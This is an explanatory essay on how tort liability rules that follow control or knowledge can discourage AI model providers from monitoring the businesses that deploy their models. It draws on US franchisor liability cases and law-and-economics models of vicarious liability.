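# Liability Rules That Discourage AI Model Providers from Monitoring Their Business Customers

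## What does it mean for a liability rule to discourage monitoring?

Liability rules determine who pays when somebody gets hurt. Some make a firm liable because it controlled another firm's conduct, knew about it, or took on the job of supervising it. Under such a rule, a firm can raise its own legal risk by monitoring its business partners, so it may decide to monitor them less. Franchise companies have faced this problem for decades. Model providers, the companies that develop general-purpose AI models and sell access to them, now face it with deployers, the businesses that build those models into their own products. A deployer's software usually reaches the model through an API, an interface that carries each request to the provider and returns the model's answer.

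Suppose a small firm uses a provider's API to run a health chatbot under its own name. The firm has instructed the model to give a definite answer every time and never to send people to a doctor. A father asks how much liquid painkiller he can give his two-year-old, the chatbot names a dose several times too high, and the child suffers liver damage. The provider and the deployer are two of the parties here. The father is the end user, and the child, who never typed a word, is the injured third party. (Often the end user is also the one who gets hurt.)

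The provider could have caught this, because the same instructions had produced a few hundred bad doses over the previous month. A reviewer who read one conversation might have taken it for an isolated error, but one who read fifty would have seen the pattern. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) similarly argues that some harms from AI assistants build up too gradually for a user to notice, while the developer is well placed to see them.

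If the provider reviews the traffic and cuts the deployer off in time, nobody gets hurt and there is no lawsuit. But monitoring can weaken the provider's legal position if it finds a danger and doesn't stop it. A reviewer might flag the app and nobody acts on it, or the provider might tell the deployer to fix its instructions and the deployer fixes only half of them. If the child is then hurt, the family's lawyer can obtain a file showing that the provider recognised the danger and, in the second case, told the deployer how to run its product. That file wouldn't exist if the provider had never looked. The family could still argue that a careful provider would have looked, but that is usually harder to win.

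The family has good reason to sue the provider, because the deployer may be judgment-proof, meaning too poor or too thinly insured to pay the damages it owes. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) describes this problem for AI legal services, where many sellers are early-stage companies with limited funds. Such a company will ignore any liability that exceeds its assets. So the deployers with the least reason to be careful are also the ones whose victims will turn to the provider for payment, and they are the ones it would be most useful for a provider to monitor.

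A liability rule discourages monitoring when monitoring raises the provider's expected costs even though it makes people safer. Suppose ten children a year are harmed when the provider doesn't monitor, and the provider ends up paying damages in one of the ten cases. Monitoring prevents six of the injuries, but the four remaining families can use the review logs as evidence, and two of them win. The provider now pays damages twice instead of once, plus the reviewers' wages, even though six fewer children are harmed. If the remaining families had won only one time in ten, as before, monitoring would have cut expected damages by more than half.

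### Monitoring, control and knowledge

People arguing about this subject often confuse three things. The first is monitoring, which here means collecting and reviewing information about how a deployer uses a model. It comes in degrees. Javadi, Cloete and colleagues (2020) point out in *Monitoring Misuse for Accountable 'Artificial Intelligence as a Service'* that providers bill by usage and so must already keep some record of requests. A provider can learn a fair amount from these records alone. For example, a customer that sends face-detection requests at a very high rate may be running population surveillance. Request counts wouldn't have exposed the health chatbot, though. A person or a program would have had to read its conversations.

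Control is the power to decide how another firm acts, whether the holder exercises that power or only reserves it by contract. For example, Anthropic's terms for school customers reserve the right to end access at the company's sole discretion if it believes there is misuse. That gives Anthropic power over whether the customer gets the model, which is much less than power over how the customer runs its business. Under an older version of Anthropic's commercial terms, the customer judges whether outputs suit its use and whether a human should review them.

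Knowledge is what a firm is aware of. Some rules treat constructive knowledge, which is what a firm should have been aware of, as equivalent. A provider can acquire knowledge without monitoring, for example through a call from a journalist, and it can know a great deal about conduct it barely controls. In *Massage Heights Franchising, LLC v. Hagman* (2025), the Texas Supreme Court found that a franchisor that had received reports of twelve assaults at one owner's locations owed no duty to a later victim, because it did not control the hiring that led to the assault.

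### Liability for one's own wrong and for another's

A suit against the provider can be based on direct or vicarious liability. Direct liability is liability for one's own wrong, such as careless supervision. Vicarious liability is liability for another's wrong because of one's relation to the wrongdoer, without any fault of one's own, as when an employer pays for an employee's carelessness on the job. In *Kerl v. Dennis Rasmussen, Inc.* (2004), the Wisconsin Supreme Court treated vicarious liability as an exception in a system otherwise based on fault. It gave the usual reasons for the exception, which are that employers can usually pay damages that employees usually can't, and that an employer who has to pay will take more care over safety. The court added that these reasons lose their force where the defendant has no control over the other's day-to-day conduct.

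That is why so much depends on the line between employees and independent contractors. An employer can direct how the work gets done. Someone who hires an independent contractor asks for a result, leaves the method to the contractor, and in general does not answer for the contractor's carelessness. As the Illinois Supreme Court explained in *Carney v. Union Pacific R.R. Co.* (2016), the test is the right to interfere, even if the hirer never uses it. Calling someone an independent contractor in the contract doesn't settle the matter either. A deployer sits a long way from the employee end of this scale; it isn't even doing the provider's work, only buying from it. (*Acting with AI* (2026) applies the same test to a person and an AI agent, which is a separate question, since there the software itself stands in the contractor's place.)

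Most direct claims would be for negligence. The plaintiff has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the injury. In Illinois, whether a duty exists depends on how foreseeable and how likely the injury was, how burdensome guarding against it would be, and the consequences of putting that burden on the defendant. A firm that keeps some control over a contractor's work, but too little to make it an employer, can also be directly liable for using that control carelessly.

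### How monitoring can raise legal risk

A court mostly shouldn't count monitoring alone as control, though that is perhaps the most familiar worry. The Illinois Supreme Court repeated a standard rule that a general right to inspect work, receive reports on it or order it stopped does not amount to control over how the contractor does it. The risk comes from what a firm does after monitoring. A provider that finds the bad doses will want to rewrite the deployer's instructions, insist on human review or approve later changes, and each of these steps brings it closer to running the deployer's product.

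In the Illinois case, a plaintiff used such steps as evidence against the defendant. A girder fell during the removal of a railway bridge and severed a worker's legs. The railroad's managers then suggested a safer way for its contractor to remove the next bridge, and the worker offered their suggestions as proof that the railroad had been in control from the start. Illinois courts may admit later precautions as evidence of control, but not of earlier negligence. The court rejected the worker's argument on these facts, saying that to accept it "would penalize a defendant's safety efforts". The railroad won, but only after about nine years of litigation and a loss in the appellate court, and with one justice dissenting. A cautious lawyer might reasonably conclude that making safety suggestions could expose a client to years of litigation, even if the client eventually wins.

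Monitoring also gives a provider knowledge, and some legal claims succeed only if the provider had that knowledge. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023) warns that where liability requires recklessness or worse, model makers might protect themselves by not inquiring into what their models say. Javadi and colleagues raised the same concern about the European Union's hosting rules as they stood in 2020, though they weren't sure the rules protected AI services. A passive host was protected until it gained actual knowledge of illegal activity, and then it had to act quickly, so providers might prefer to "play dumb". Knowledge matters in negligence too, because a provider that has seen the same error for a month can hardly call the resulting injury unforeseeable.

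A firm that starts to protect people when it had no duty to do so may also take on a duty to do it carefully. Failing in that duty is called negligent undertaking. The Texas Supreme Court requires that the defendant undertook services it knew or should have known were necessary for another's protection, and that either its carelessness increased the risk or the harm came from reliance on the undertaking. *On Duty* (2020) recounts that some franchisors have come under this duty after imposing security rules on their outlets and enforcing them by on-site inspection. The Georgia Court of Appeals (2002) accepted the general principle but declined to apply it to a franchisor that had followed up on bad inspection results.

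The chatbot family would struggle to meet these conditions. The father didn't rely on a review he had never heard of, and a sloppy review left his child no worse off than no review would have. Their better argument would be that the deployer dropped its own checks because it thought the provider was already checking. A provider that advertises its monitoring to customers is therefore more exposed to this argument than one that monitors without telling them.

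Records create no liability by themselves, but they make control, knowledge and carelessness much easier to prove. *Operational Agency* (2026) notes that a company's internal safety reports and risk analyses are admissible to show what it knew or could have foreseen, and treats AI-generated logs as their modern equivalent. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that developers therefore have a perverse incentive not to put dangers in writing, and quotes published legal advice that warns companies about engineers who report a design problem by email. It proposes requiring the documentation, so that no firm gains by leaving it out. Hiding existing records is a poorer strategy. Under the EU's revised product liability directive, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) summarises it, a court presumes that a product was defective if the claimant shows damage and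 the defendant withholds technical evidence that the court has ordered it to produce. This presumption is a threat to a firm that has logs, but its effect on a firm that never kept any is less clear.

### How monitoring can lower it

A provider that doesn't monitor its customers also faces legal risk. The most obvious legal benefit of monitoring is that it can prevent injuries that would lead to lawsuits. Vetting customers before the sale isn't enough to get the same benefit. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) describes firms that modify another developer's model as numerous, varied and growing in number, and says the original developer is unlikely to predict the risks of every modification.

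Monitoring is also evidence of care when something goes wrong. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that transparency reduces responsible developers' exposure to liability. It also argues that public commitments by AI companies to safety standards strengthen the case that reasonable care requires those standards, which weakens the legal position of a company that makes such a commitment and doesn't follow through.

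And a court may not accept ignorance as a defense. *Operational Agency* points out that product sellers can face liability for what reasonable testing would have revealed. It also cites the tugboat operators who had a duty to carry radio receivers for storm warnings, even though this was not customary in their trade. It argues that a developer who ignores warnings it already has is in a worse position than those operators. But the operators' position was also weak, and a provider that chose not to look resembles them more closely. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* goes further and proposes that the duty of care developers owe their users should include a duty to find out. A developer who calls monitoring infeasible would then have to submit that claim to outside review.

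A liability rule that requires actual knowledge rewards a provider for staying ignorant, while a negligence rule based on what a careful provider would have found out can encourage it to monitor. The incentive also depends on whether the provider can act on what it finds. A provider that flags ten thousand suspicious deployers but has enough staff to deal with only five hundred is in a difficult legal position, because it knows about thousands it hasn't dealt with.

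### Why franchising is the comparison

In a franchise, a brand owner (the franchisor) licenses legally independent businesses (franchisees) to trade under its name and by its methods. Under the US federal definition, in the eCFR's *Disclosure Requirements and Prohibitions Concerning Franchising* (2007), the franchisee gets to use the franchisor's trademark, the franchisor has significant control over the franchisee's method of operation or gives significant help with it, and the franchisee makes a required payment. State definitions vary, though mostly not by much, according to *Franchising* (2026), a practitioners' guide.

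A franchisor has to police its franchisees, because customers see a single brand and a dirty kitchen in one town hurts sales in the next. A plaintiff may then cite that policing in a lawsuit against the franchisor. Law360's *Vicarious Liability* (2012) calls this the franchisor's quandary, because control helps to define a franchise and is also the touchstone of vicarious liability. That slightly overstates the problem, since significant assistance can satisfy the definition without control, and the Federal Trade Commission's guidance, reproduced in *The "Significant Control or Assistance" Element*, does not count a right of inspection designed solely to protect a trademark as significant control. But a chain that wants uniform food in every outlet needs more than a right to inspect.

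A model provider is in a similar position in several ways. It takes payment from many firms that it neither owns nor employs, sets rules for what they may do, can cut them off, and may face claims from people they injure. The largest difference is that a deployer often trades under its own brand. Many customers of a franchised restaurant can argue that they thought they were dealing with the franchisor, but the father in the example would have trouble making that argument about the provider because he may never have heard of it. But the provider also lacks much of the franchisor's commercial reason to keep watching. Javadi and colleagues expect providers to worry about a scandal in an app with a "Powered by" label, and some will. Where there is no such label, a provider has less reason to keep watching despite the fear of liability, and it might stop at a level of legal risk that a restaurant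 chain would accept.

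## When do courts hold a franchisor liable for a franchisee's wrongs?

A franchisor has a legal reason to monitor its franchisees as well as a commercial one. Under US trademark law, a company that licenses its brand name has to control the quality of what licensees sell under it, because customers can't rely on the name if every licensee sells whatever it likes. An owner that licenses its mark without quality control, which lawyers call naked licensing, can lose its rights in the mark, because a court may treat the mark as abandoned even if it is still in use. In a footnote to the California Supreme Court's *Patterson v. Domino's Pizza* (2014), the majority cited commentary that describes this duty as an obligation to monitor how licensees use the mark and how good their products are.

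But the same control can make the franchisor liable. An agent, as the Oregon Court of Appeals' *Viado v. Domino's Pizza, LLC* (2009) defines the term, is someone who acts on another's behalf and is subject to the other's control. If the control extends to how the agent physically does the work, the other party usually has to pay for the agent's carelessness. So a plaintiff can take the manual and inspection reports that keep a trademark alive and offer them as proof that the franchisor was in charge. (A model provider escapes this part of the problem when the deployer doesn't use the provider's brand, since there is then no trademark to protect.)

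In the 1960s and 1970s, several courts accepted that kind of proof, at least as sufficient for a plaintiff to reach trial. Most of the cases below concern summary judgment, a ruling before trial that no reasonable jury could find for the other side. A franchisor that can't get summary judgment has to settle or face a jury. In 1967, a federal court in Wisconsin refused to dismiss the car-rental company Avis from a suit over a crash caused by a licensee's employee. The licensee had to send Avis monthly reports, use its rental forms and follow its manual, and Avis could end the contract if the licensee fell short. A Delaware court similarly sent Dairy Queen to trial over a defective glass door.

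Schepler and Wolf (2013) trace how courts moved from that approach to a narrower one, often called the instrumentality test. Under this test, a court asks whether the franchisor controlled the particular thing that caused the injury, and general control over the brand doesn't count.

### The Arby's shooting

*Kerl v. Dennis Rasmussen, Inc.* is a leading statement of the narrower test. Dennis Rasmussen's company ran an Arby's restaurant in Madison, Wisconsin, as a franchisee. In early 1999, its manager hired Harvey Pierce, a county jail inmate on work release. According to the Wisconsin Court of Appeals' 2003 opinion, she believed he had been convicted of some form of battery, but his conviction was for sexual assault. Pierce verbally abused his co-workers, and the manager did nothing when several of them complained or when one told her he had sold Pierce a weapon. In June, Pierce left during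 his shift, walked to the car park of a nearby Wal-Mart, and shot his former girlfriend, Robin Kerl, and her fiancé, David Jones, before killing himself. Jones died, and Kerl survived with permanent disabilities.

Kerl and the estate of Jones sued the franchisee for negligently supervising Pierce, and argued that Arby's was vicariously liable for that negligence. They could rely on many contract terms. The franchisee had to follow Arby's manual strictly, buy from approved suppliers and keep records to Arby's satisfaction. Arby's could inspect the restaurant, test the food and end the licence if the franchisee didn't fix a breach.

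The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled for Arby's in 2004. Its main worry about the ordinary control test was that nearly every franchise agreement sets standards like these, so nearly every franchisor would be liable for nearly everything its franchisees did wrong. It also doubted that the standards amounted to control in the relevant sense. Unlike an employer, which pays its workers and supervises them from day to day, a franchisor collects payment from the franchisee, and if it puts its standards in a contract, it probably isn't planning to run the restaurant itself. The standards also protect the trademark, and the court quoted an earlier federal court's statement that Congress had not meant trademark law to turn licensors into principals.

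The court's last reason is weaker. The court doubted that vicarious liability would improve safety much where the franchisor doesn't supervise daily operations. It treated the amount of supervision as fixed, but a liability rule can change how much a franchisor chooses to supervise.

The court adopted the rule that a franchisor is vicariously liable only if it controls, or has the right to control, the daily operation of "the specific aspect of the franchisee's business" that allegedly caused the harm. Here that aspect was the supervision of employees, which the contract left to the franchisee. Arby's could end the licence over a breach but couldn't manage the staff itself, and the court did not treat the power to end the licence as equivalent to the power to manage staff.

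### What if the franchisor controls the thing that went wrong?

Arby's had an easy case, because it had never told its franchisee whether to hire prisoners or how to handle a threatening employee. Judge Lundsten made this point in a concurrence at the court of appeals. He agreed that Arby's should win, but he thought the new test was unnecessary and didn't see how it would work in a harder case. Suppose a franchisor sets detailed cleanliness rules and has the right to inspect and to end the contract if the franchisee breaks them. The franchisee does break them, and a customer dies of food poisoning. The franchisor set the rules for hygiene, the specific activity that caused the death, which suggests that it is liable. But the majority had also approved of decisions in which inspection and termination rights were not enough to make a franchisor liable, which suggests that it isn't.

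The Wisconsin Law Journal's *Franchisors Case Analysis* (2003) agreed that the majority hadn't answered his questions and was sending "markedly mixed signals". The Wisconsin Supreme Court adopted much the same test the next year but didn't answer the questions either.

*Miller v. McDonald's Corp.*, a 1997 Oregon appellate decision, shows how a franchisor can lose. A customer bit into a sapphire in a Big Mac. McDonald's had prescribed precise methods for handling and preparing food, and regularly inspected the restaurant to check that the franchisee followed them. The court sent the case to a jury because there was evidence that McDonald's had the right to control the part of the business that caused the injury. The Wisconsin Supreme Court found *Miller* hard to reconcile with the general rule that quality standards aren't enough to make a franchisor liable, though it noted that the Oregon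 court had at least looked at the right part of the business. The court of appeals distinguished *Miller* partly because McDonald's carried out those inspections.

Other courts have ruled for the franchisor on similar facts. In Georgia in 2000, a customer who caught hepatitis A from food at a Schlotzsky's sandwich shop lost to the franchisor without a trial, even though the franchisor had mandatory standards for preparing food. In 2012, the Idaho Supreme Court held that Burger King wasn't liable to a customer for a franchisee's failure to deal with snow and ice, even though Burger King's manual required franchisees to clear it as soon as possible. In *Viado*, Oregon's own court of appeals upheld summary judgment for Domino's despite the company's detailed standards. *Miller* is therefore a minority result, but a franchisor can't be sure that a court won't follow it.

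Food safety is also the riskiest thing for a franchisor to stop checking, because trademark law requires it to control product quality. In Lundsten's example, the franchisor must choose between some risk of vicarious liability and some risk to its trademark. Arby's never faced that choice over Pierce, because a franchisor doesn't lose its trademark by failing to vet a franchisee's kitchen staff.

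### Domino's and the harassment complaint

*Patterson v. Domino's Pizza* was a harder case than *Kerl*, because the franchisor had some involvement in the events behind the suit. In November 2008, Daniel Poff, who owned a Domino's franchise in Southern California, hired a young woman named Taylor Patterson to serve customers. She alleged that an assistant manager, Renee Miranda, made lewd comments and groped her whenever they shared a shift. She told Poff and her father, and her father called the police and Domino's. Domino's area representative, Claudia Lee, then told Poff he had to "get rid of this guy". Poff suspended Miranda, who lost his job when he stopped turning up for work. Patterson resigned soon afterwards and sued Miranda, Poff's company and Domino's. By the following summer, Domino's had terminated the franchise and Poff had apparently filed for bankruptcy, so Domino's was probably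 the only defendant with much money.

The California Supreme Court ruled for Domino's by four votes to three. The majority accepted that Domino's enforced its standards vigorously. Lee monitored 101 stores, other inspectors visited, and anonymous callers placed test orders. But the majority held that enforcing brand standards doesn't make a franchisor responsible for how a franchisee's employees treat each other. The franchisor is responsible for that only if it has kept or assumed a general right of control over things like hiring, supervision, discipline and dismissal. Poff had hired Patterson on the spot, written his own harassment policy, trained his managers in it, and decided to suspend Miranda. The majority read Lee's remark as advice because she attached no threat to it and Poff investigated instead of simply firing Miranda.

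The majority also counted in Domino's favour that it had no procedure for monitoring or reporting harassment complaints among franchisees' employees. Domino's director of franchise services had testified that its human resources department gave franchisees no guidance on personnel problems, and that a franchisee who asked would be told to sort it out himself or hire a lawyer. It is reasonable to treat this as evidence about control, because a company that never deals with complaints probably isn't controlling discipline. But doing so also gives franchisors a bad incentive to avoid monitoring complaints. The majority did add that a franchisor with the relevant kind of control can't escape liability merely by having no harassment policy, but that gives a franchisor without such control no reason to start collecting complaints.

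Justice Werdegar, writing for the three dissenters, mostly accepted the majority's statement of the law but thought a jury should have heard the facts. Poff had testified that he fired another manager, Dave Knight, after strong hints that there would be problems if he didn't, and that franchisees who ignored Lee's suggestions went out of business very quickly. Werdegar argued that if Domino's could force Poff to fire people, it was their joint employer (a firm that shares legal responsibility for another firm's workers because it controls their working conditions). She thought the majority relied too much on a contract written to avoid liability and too little on how the two companies actually dealt with each other. The majority replied that Knight's case was about protecting the brand, since he had been delivering other companies' food in Domino's bags.

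From both opinions, I think Lee's remark about Miranda was Patterson's best evidence. It was also good advice on the facts Patterson alleged. A franchisor that wanted to avoid another such suit might tell its representatives not to comment on franchisees' employees.

### Negligent undertaking

The specific-activity test limits vicarious liability. It doesn't settle whether the franchisor itself was negligent, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court carefully distinguished the two questions. Claims for negligent undertaking are direct claims, and they penalise monitoring more directly than anything in *Kerl* or *Patterson* because the plaintiff alleges that the franchisor began to protect people and did it badly.

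The best-known example comes from a McDonald's in Oak Forest, Illinois. In November 1979, a robber got into the restaurant after closing, while six teenage girls and young women were cleaning up. He shot and killed Laura Martin and assaulted two of her colleagues. McDonald's Corporation had a security department and a security manual that its staff called a bible. Four weeks before the robbery, its regional security manager had visited the restaurant, changed the locks, ordered an alarm for the back door and told the store's manager that nobody should use that door after dark. But he didn't go back to check. The employees went on taking rubbish out through the back door at night, and several of them later testified that nobody had told them not to.

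In *Martin v. McDonald's Corp.* (1991), an Illinois appellate court upheld awards of about $1 million to Laura Martin's parents and $125,000 to each of the two survivors. McDonald's argued that it had only undertaken to inspect and warn, but its own managers testified that their job included following up. *On Duty* explains that McDonald's breached its duty by not making follow-up inspections. The restaurant's owner was a separate McDonald's company with no security supervisor of its own, so the corporation's staff did that job directly. This makes the case a little unusual, since an ordinary franchisor would be less directly involved.

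*Decker v. Domino's Pizza* (1994) applied the same reasoning after an armed robbery at a Domino's franchise. Domino's had studied how to prevent robberies and required every store to use a cash-handling system, including safes that open only after a delay. It also ran a security hotline and employed a consultant who checked that franchisees complied. The court upheld the jury's verdict for an injured worker, reasoning that Domino's had undertaken to protect the store's employees and had not done so with reasonable care.

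Franchisors that were less involved in their franchisees' security have done better in court. 7-Eleven's parent company gave its Illinois franchisees a robbery-prevention kit, offered training and paid for an optional security system. After a customer sexually assaulted a 19-year-old clerk working alone at night, the clerk sued the company. The Wisconsin Court of Appeals, summarising the case, explained that she lost because the franchisee could decide whether to adopt any of these measures. The franchisee had testified that the company never monitored whether she passed the safety information on to her employees. The Wisconsin court also cited an Indiana case in which mere suggestions about security created no duty. After seven people were murdered at a Brown's Chicken restaurant in Illinois, the franchisor avoided liability in part because its inspectors checked food safety but never crime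 prevention.

These results follow the principle that a firm's duty goes only as far as what it took on. A firm that takes on a whole security programme and carries it out carefully hasn't breached its duty, but this can be hard to prove to a jury after somebody has died, and an inspector could nearly always have made one more visit. McDonald's, which visited the restaurant once and paid more than a million dollars, would have had a much better defence if it had only posted a leaflet, though that would not have made Laura Martin any safer.

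Courts have kept some limits on these claims. In 2017, an Illinois court rejected a claim against the franchisor of Planet Fitness after customers discovered someone had filmed them in a gym's tanning room. According to Lathrop GPM's *Illinois Appellate Court Upholds Dismissal of Emotional Distress Suit Against Franchisor*, the plaintiffs argued that the franchisor had voluntarily undertaken to make sure the gym protected customers' privacy.

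A franchisor can also face liability over a rule that nobody enforces. In *Bruntjen v. Bethalto Pizza, LLC* (Illinois Appellate Court, 2014), a man suffered severe brain injuries when a pizza delivery car crossed the centre line. The franchisor, Imo's, had a written policy on drivers' records that should have disqualified the driver, and the court found that Imo's owed the injured man a duty of care.

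In June 2026, another panel of the same court read that decision narrowly. A guard working for a security contractor had shot a bystander, and a jury awarded the bystander $7 million against the housing authority that hired the contractor, according to Buchalter's *Taylor v. Chicago Housing Authority* (2026). The authority's contract required guards to have three years' experience, but this guard had none, and the authority hadn't checked. The court threw out the verdict, holding that a contract requirement doesn't by itself create a duty to the public. It explained that in *Bruntjen*, Imo's had also made the danger worse, with a very large delivery area and financial incentives that encouraged young drivers to speed. The order is unpublished and no franchisor was a party, so its value as precedent is limited. Still, it would help a franchisor that writes a safety standard and doesn't enforce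 it.

### Liability from the brand or from knowledge

Under apparent agency, a franchisor can also be liable without controlling anything, if the public reasonably takes the franchisee for the franchisor. The plaintiff must show that the franchisor created this impression and that the plaintiff relied on it. Reliance is often harder to prove. LexPlug's *O'Banner v. McDonald's Corp* describes a 1996 Illinois Supreme Court decision about a man who slipped in the restroom of a franchised McDonald's. To win on this theory, he had to show that he went to the restaurant because he believed he was dealing with McDonald's itself. The woman in *Miller* had stronger evidence of reliance because she had gone to the restaurant assuming that McDonald's owned and ran it, and the court let a jury consider her apparent agency claim as well.

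Monitoring makes little difference to such a claim, because customers don't normally know whether a franchisor inspects its outlets. A franchisor therefore gains nothing here by avoiding inspections, but it can reduce the risk by making clear who owns each outlet.

Knowledge of earlier incidents matters more in some areas of law than in others. In *Massage Heights*, the Texas Supreme Court looked first at whether the franchisor had control, so reports of earlier assaults weren't enough to make it liable. Knowledge matters more in sex trafficking suits against hotel franchisors, because a federal statute lets victims sue anyone who knowingly benefits from taking part in a venture and who knew or should have known that the venture was engaged in trafficking. Hotel franchisors collect royalties on room revenue, including revenue from rooms that traffickers rent, so victims have argued that the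 franchisors profited from trafficking they should have noticed.

Courts have disagreed about how far franchisor liability extends. In *M.A. v. Wyndham Hotels & Resorts* (2019), a federal trial court in Ohio let trafficking claims against several hotel brands proceed. In *Doe #1 v. Red Roof Inns* (2021), the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal of such claims against franchisors. It held that collecting royalties and overseeing hotels did not amount to taking part in a common undertaking with the traffickers.

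The two parts of the statute affect monitoring differently. Ignorance isn't a complete defence for a franchisor that ignores warning signs, because the plaintiff only has to show that it "should have known". But the plaintiff must also prove participation, and a franchisor might reasonably think this will be harder if it has less to do with running the hotel. Inspectors' reports could also help the plaintiff by showing what the brand actually knew, which is easier than arguing about what it should have known.

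### What a franchisor's lawyer would advise

Most brand inspections probably carry little risk of liability for a franchisor. It can check food, packaging, cleanliness and signs against written standards, send mystery shoppers, collect sales data, and threaten to end the contract if the franchisee doesn't fix a problem. Courts have said many times that this generally isn't enough for vicarious liability. Inspections are riskier when the product itself hurts someone, as in *Miller*, but a lawyer would be unlikely to tell a restaurant chain to stop inspecting its food for that reason.

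The advice to franchisors would be to avoid managing franchisees' employees. The contract should give hiring, training, supervision and discipline to the franchisee, and field representatives should act accordingly. If a representative sees a problem employee, she can report that the store is in breach of a brand standard and let the owner decide what to do. *Drafting Franchise Agreements After* (2016), a practitioners' article with sample clauses, notes that courts have struggled to apply the control test to franchising, so careful wording can help. But wording isn't conclusive, and Buchalter advises that the franchisor must also maintain the separation in practice.

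Franchisors need to think most carefully about security and other protective programmes. A franchisor can offer optional advice and equipment, as 7-Eleven's parent did, or it can make a programme compulsory and pay for enough staff to follow up on every problem they find. It risks liability if it announces compulsory rules, sends an inspector who finds problems, and then doesn't send anyone back. Many franchisors with compulsory programmes would do this in a bad budget year, so a cautious lawyer would often recommend the optional version even where the compulsory one would prevent more injuries.

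The specific-activity test therefore solves a good part of the original problem, because a franchisor can take ordinary steps to protect its trademark without becoming liable for every assault and car crash at its outlets. The test helps much less when the franchisor monitors the activity that causes the harm, and it is no defence to a claim of negligent undertaking. Under these cases, a franchisor's safest course is often to monitor what the brand needs and leave the franchisee's other risks alone, including some it could reduce.

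## Why would liability that follows control lead a firm to watch less?

A franchisor has a legal reason to leave some risks alone only if it matters whether the law holds the franchisor or the franchisee liable. In the simplest economic model, it doesn't matter. Economists call the business that engages someone else the principal and the one that does the work the agent. They use these words more loosely than courts do, so they count a franchisee as an agent even if a court would call it an independent contractor.

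### When it doesn't matter who is liable

Lewis Kornhauser published a version of this result in 1982, and Sykes explains the reasoning in *The Economics of Vicarious Liability* (1984). Suppose victims can sue only the franchisee, and the franchisor and franchisee have set a royalty on that basis. If the law changes so that victims can also collect from the franchisor, the two businesses can restore the old arrangement by agreeing that the franchisee will reimburse the franchisor for any damages it pays. The same people then bear the cost of accidents, so they have the same reasons to be careful as before.

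This works only if the franchisee can pay any judgment in full and the two businesses can make and enforce such agreements cheaply. Sykes thought both conditions often fail. Reimbursement may require a second lawsuit, and he cited evidence that principals very rarely bring one against their agents.

Insolvency is the bigger problem, because the franchisor and the franchisee can profit from it. If a franchisee with $100,000 causes $1,000,000 of harm and only the franchisee is liable, the victim cannot recover the other $900,000. If the chance of such an accident is 4% a year, the two businesses save an average of $36,000 a year because the franchisee can't pay in full, and they can divide that saving by adjusting the royalty. They would lose it if the franchisee bought full insurance.

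Sykes illustrates this with *Smith v. Cities Service Oil Co.*, a 1965 federal appeals case. A service station operator poured gasoline into a hot carburetor, the gasoline can caught fire, and he threw it onto the plaintiff, who was badly burned. The operator was the station's eleventh in less than seven years. He had little if any insurance, and he filed for bankruptcy about eight months after the accident. The oil company owned the land, the building and the main equipment, so the plaintiff couldn't collect from those either. The company had cut the operator's rent to a dollar a month for several months, and later guaranteed him earnings of $335 a month for three months, because it wanted somebody there selling its products. The court still held that he was an independent contractor because he ran the station from day to day, so the company wasn't liable.

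Sykes thought this result was almost certainly inefficient. He argued that oil companies could have inspected their stations quite cheaply, because their representatives already visited to sell and deliver gasoline. But an oil company that doesn't pay for accidents has little reason to ask its representatives to look for hazards.

### Giving up control to escape liability

There is a good economic argument for tying liability to control. Kraakman (1998), in *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability*, explains that making a principal pay is more likely to be worthwhile if the principal can monitor its agent or otherwise control the risks the agent takes. If the principal can see careless work, it can order the agent to stop and end the contract if he doesn't. Otherwise it has to reward good outcomes and punish bad ones, and a financial penalty has no effect on an agent who would be bankrupt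 anyway.

A firm can choose how much control to have. Sykes objects in a footnote that a test based on what the contract says about control lets a principal avoid liability by agreeing not to control the agent. He bases his own analysis on how well the principal could observe the agent at a reasonable cost, whether or not it does so. A franchisor that could easily inspect its outlets would therefore gain no advantage by choosing not to.

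Arlen and MacLeod (2005), in *Beyond Master-Servant*, develop this into a general criticism of vicarious liability. Because organisations are liable for the wrongs of their employees but not those of independent contractors, they have a reason to avoid direct control even where it would be an efficient way to make people careful. They also have a reason to hire judgment-proof contractors. These incentives reinforce each other, because a firm that gives up control to escape liability saves the most by hiring a contractor who has few assets to lose and so charges less for taking on the risk.

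They criticize the line between employees and contractors, and ordinary inspections rarely move a franchisor across that line. So the argument applies best to monitoring that is useful only if the franchisor then tells the franchisee what to do.

### The same monitoring under four liability rules

Suppose a franchisee has a 4% chance each year of causing an accident that does $1,000,000 of harm, so the expected harm is $40,000 a year. The franchisor can spend $5,000 a year to monitor the franchisee and correct the problems it finds, which cuts the chance of an accident to 2% and the expected harm to $20,000. Monitoring therefore produces a net gain to society of $15,000 a year.

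Assume for now that the franchisor gets no other benefit from monitoring and can't pass any of its costs to the franchisee. Its expected yearly costs then depend on the liability rule:

| When is the franchisor liable? | Cost without monitoring | Cost with monitoring | Does it monitor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only if it monitors, and then in half of accidents | $0 | $15,000 | No |
| Never | $0 | $5,000 | No |
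| Always | $40,000 | $25,000 | Yes |
| Unless it monitors | $40,000 | $5,000 | Yes |

The first rule is a crude version of liability that follows control. If the franchisor monitors, it pays $5,000 for monitoring and half of the remaining $20,000 in expected damages. If it doesn't, it pays nothing, even though there are twice as many accidents.

A franchisor that is never liable doesn't monitor either, because all the savings go to other people. But monitoring would cost it only $5,000, a third of what it would cost under the control-based rule. The control-based rule therefore discourages monitoring, while immunity only fails to encourage it.

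If the franchisor is always liable, monitoring saves it $15,000, the same amount it saves society. The franchisor's saving rises to $35,000 if monitoring frees it from liability altogether. That creates a different risk, because a court could require too much monitoring. A franchisor would be willing to spend almost $40,000 on monitoring to escape a $40,000 liability, even if the monitoring prevented only $20,000 of harm.

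### When the effect disappears

The franchisor's incentive changes if the franchisee can pay damages. Suppose the franchisee is liable for every accident, has at least $1,000,000 and can bargain with the franchisor. Under the control-based rule, the two businesses together then pay $40,000 a year in expected damages without monitoring and $20,000 with it. Monitoring costs $5,000, so it leaves them $15,000 better off, which is also society's gain.

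They can divide this gain with an indemnity, a promise by the franchisee to cover any damages the franchisor has to pay. The franchisee might also pay the franchisor $12,500 a year for the monitoring. The franchisee's total cost would then be $32,500 instead of $40,000, and the franchisor would make $7,500 after paying for the monitoring. Because both are better off, the control-based rule no longer discourages the franchisor from monitoring.

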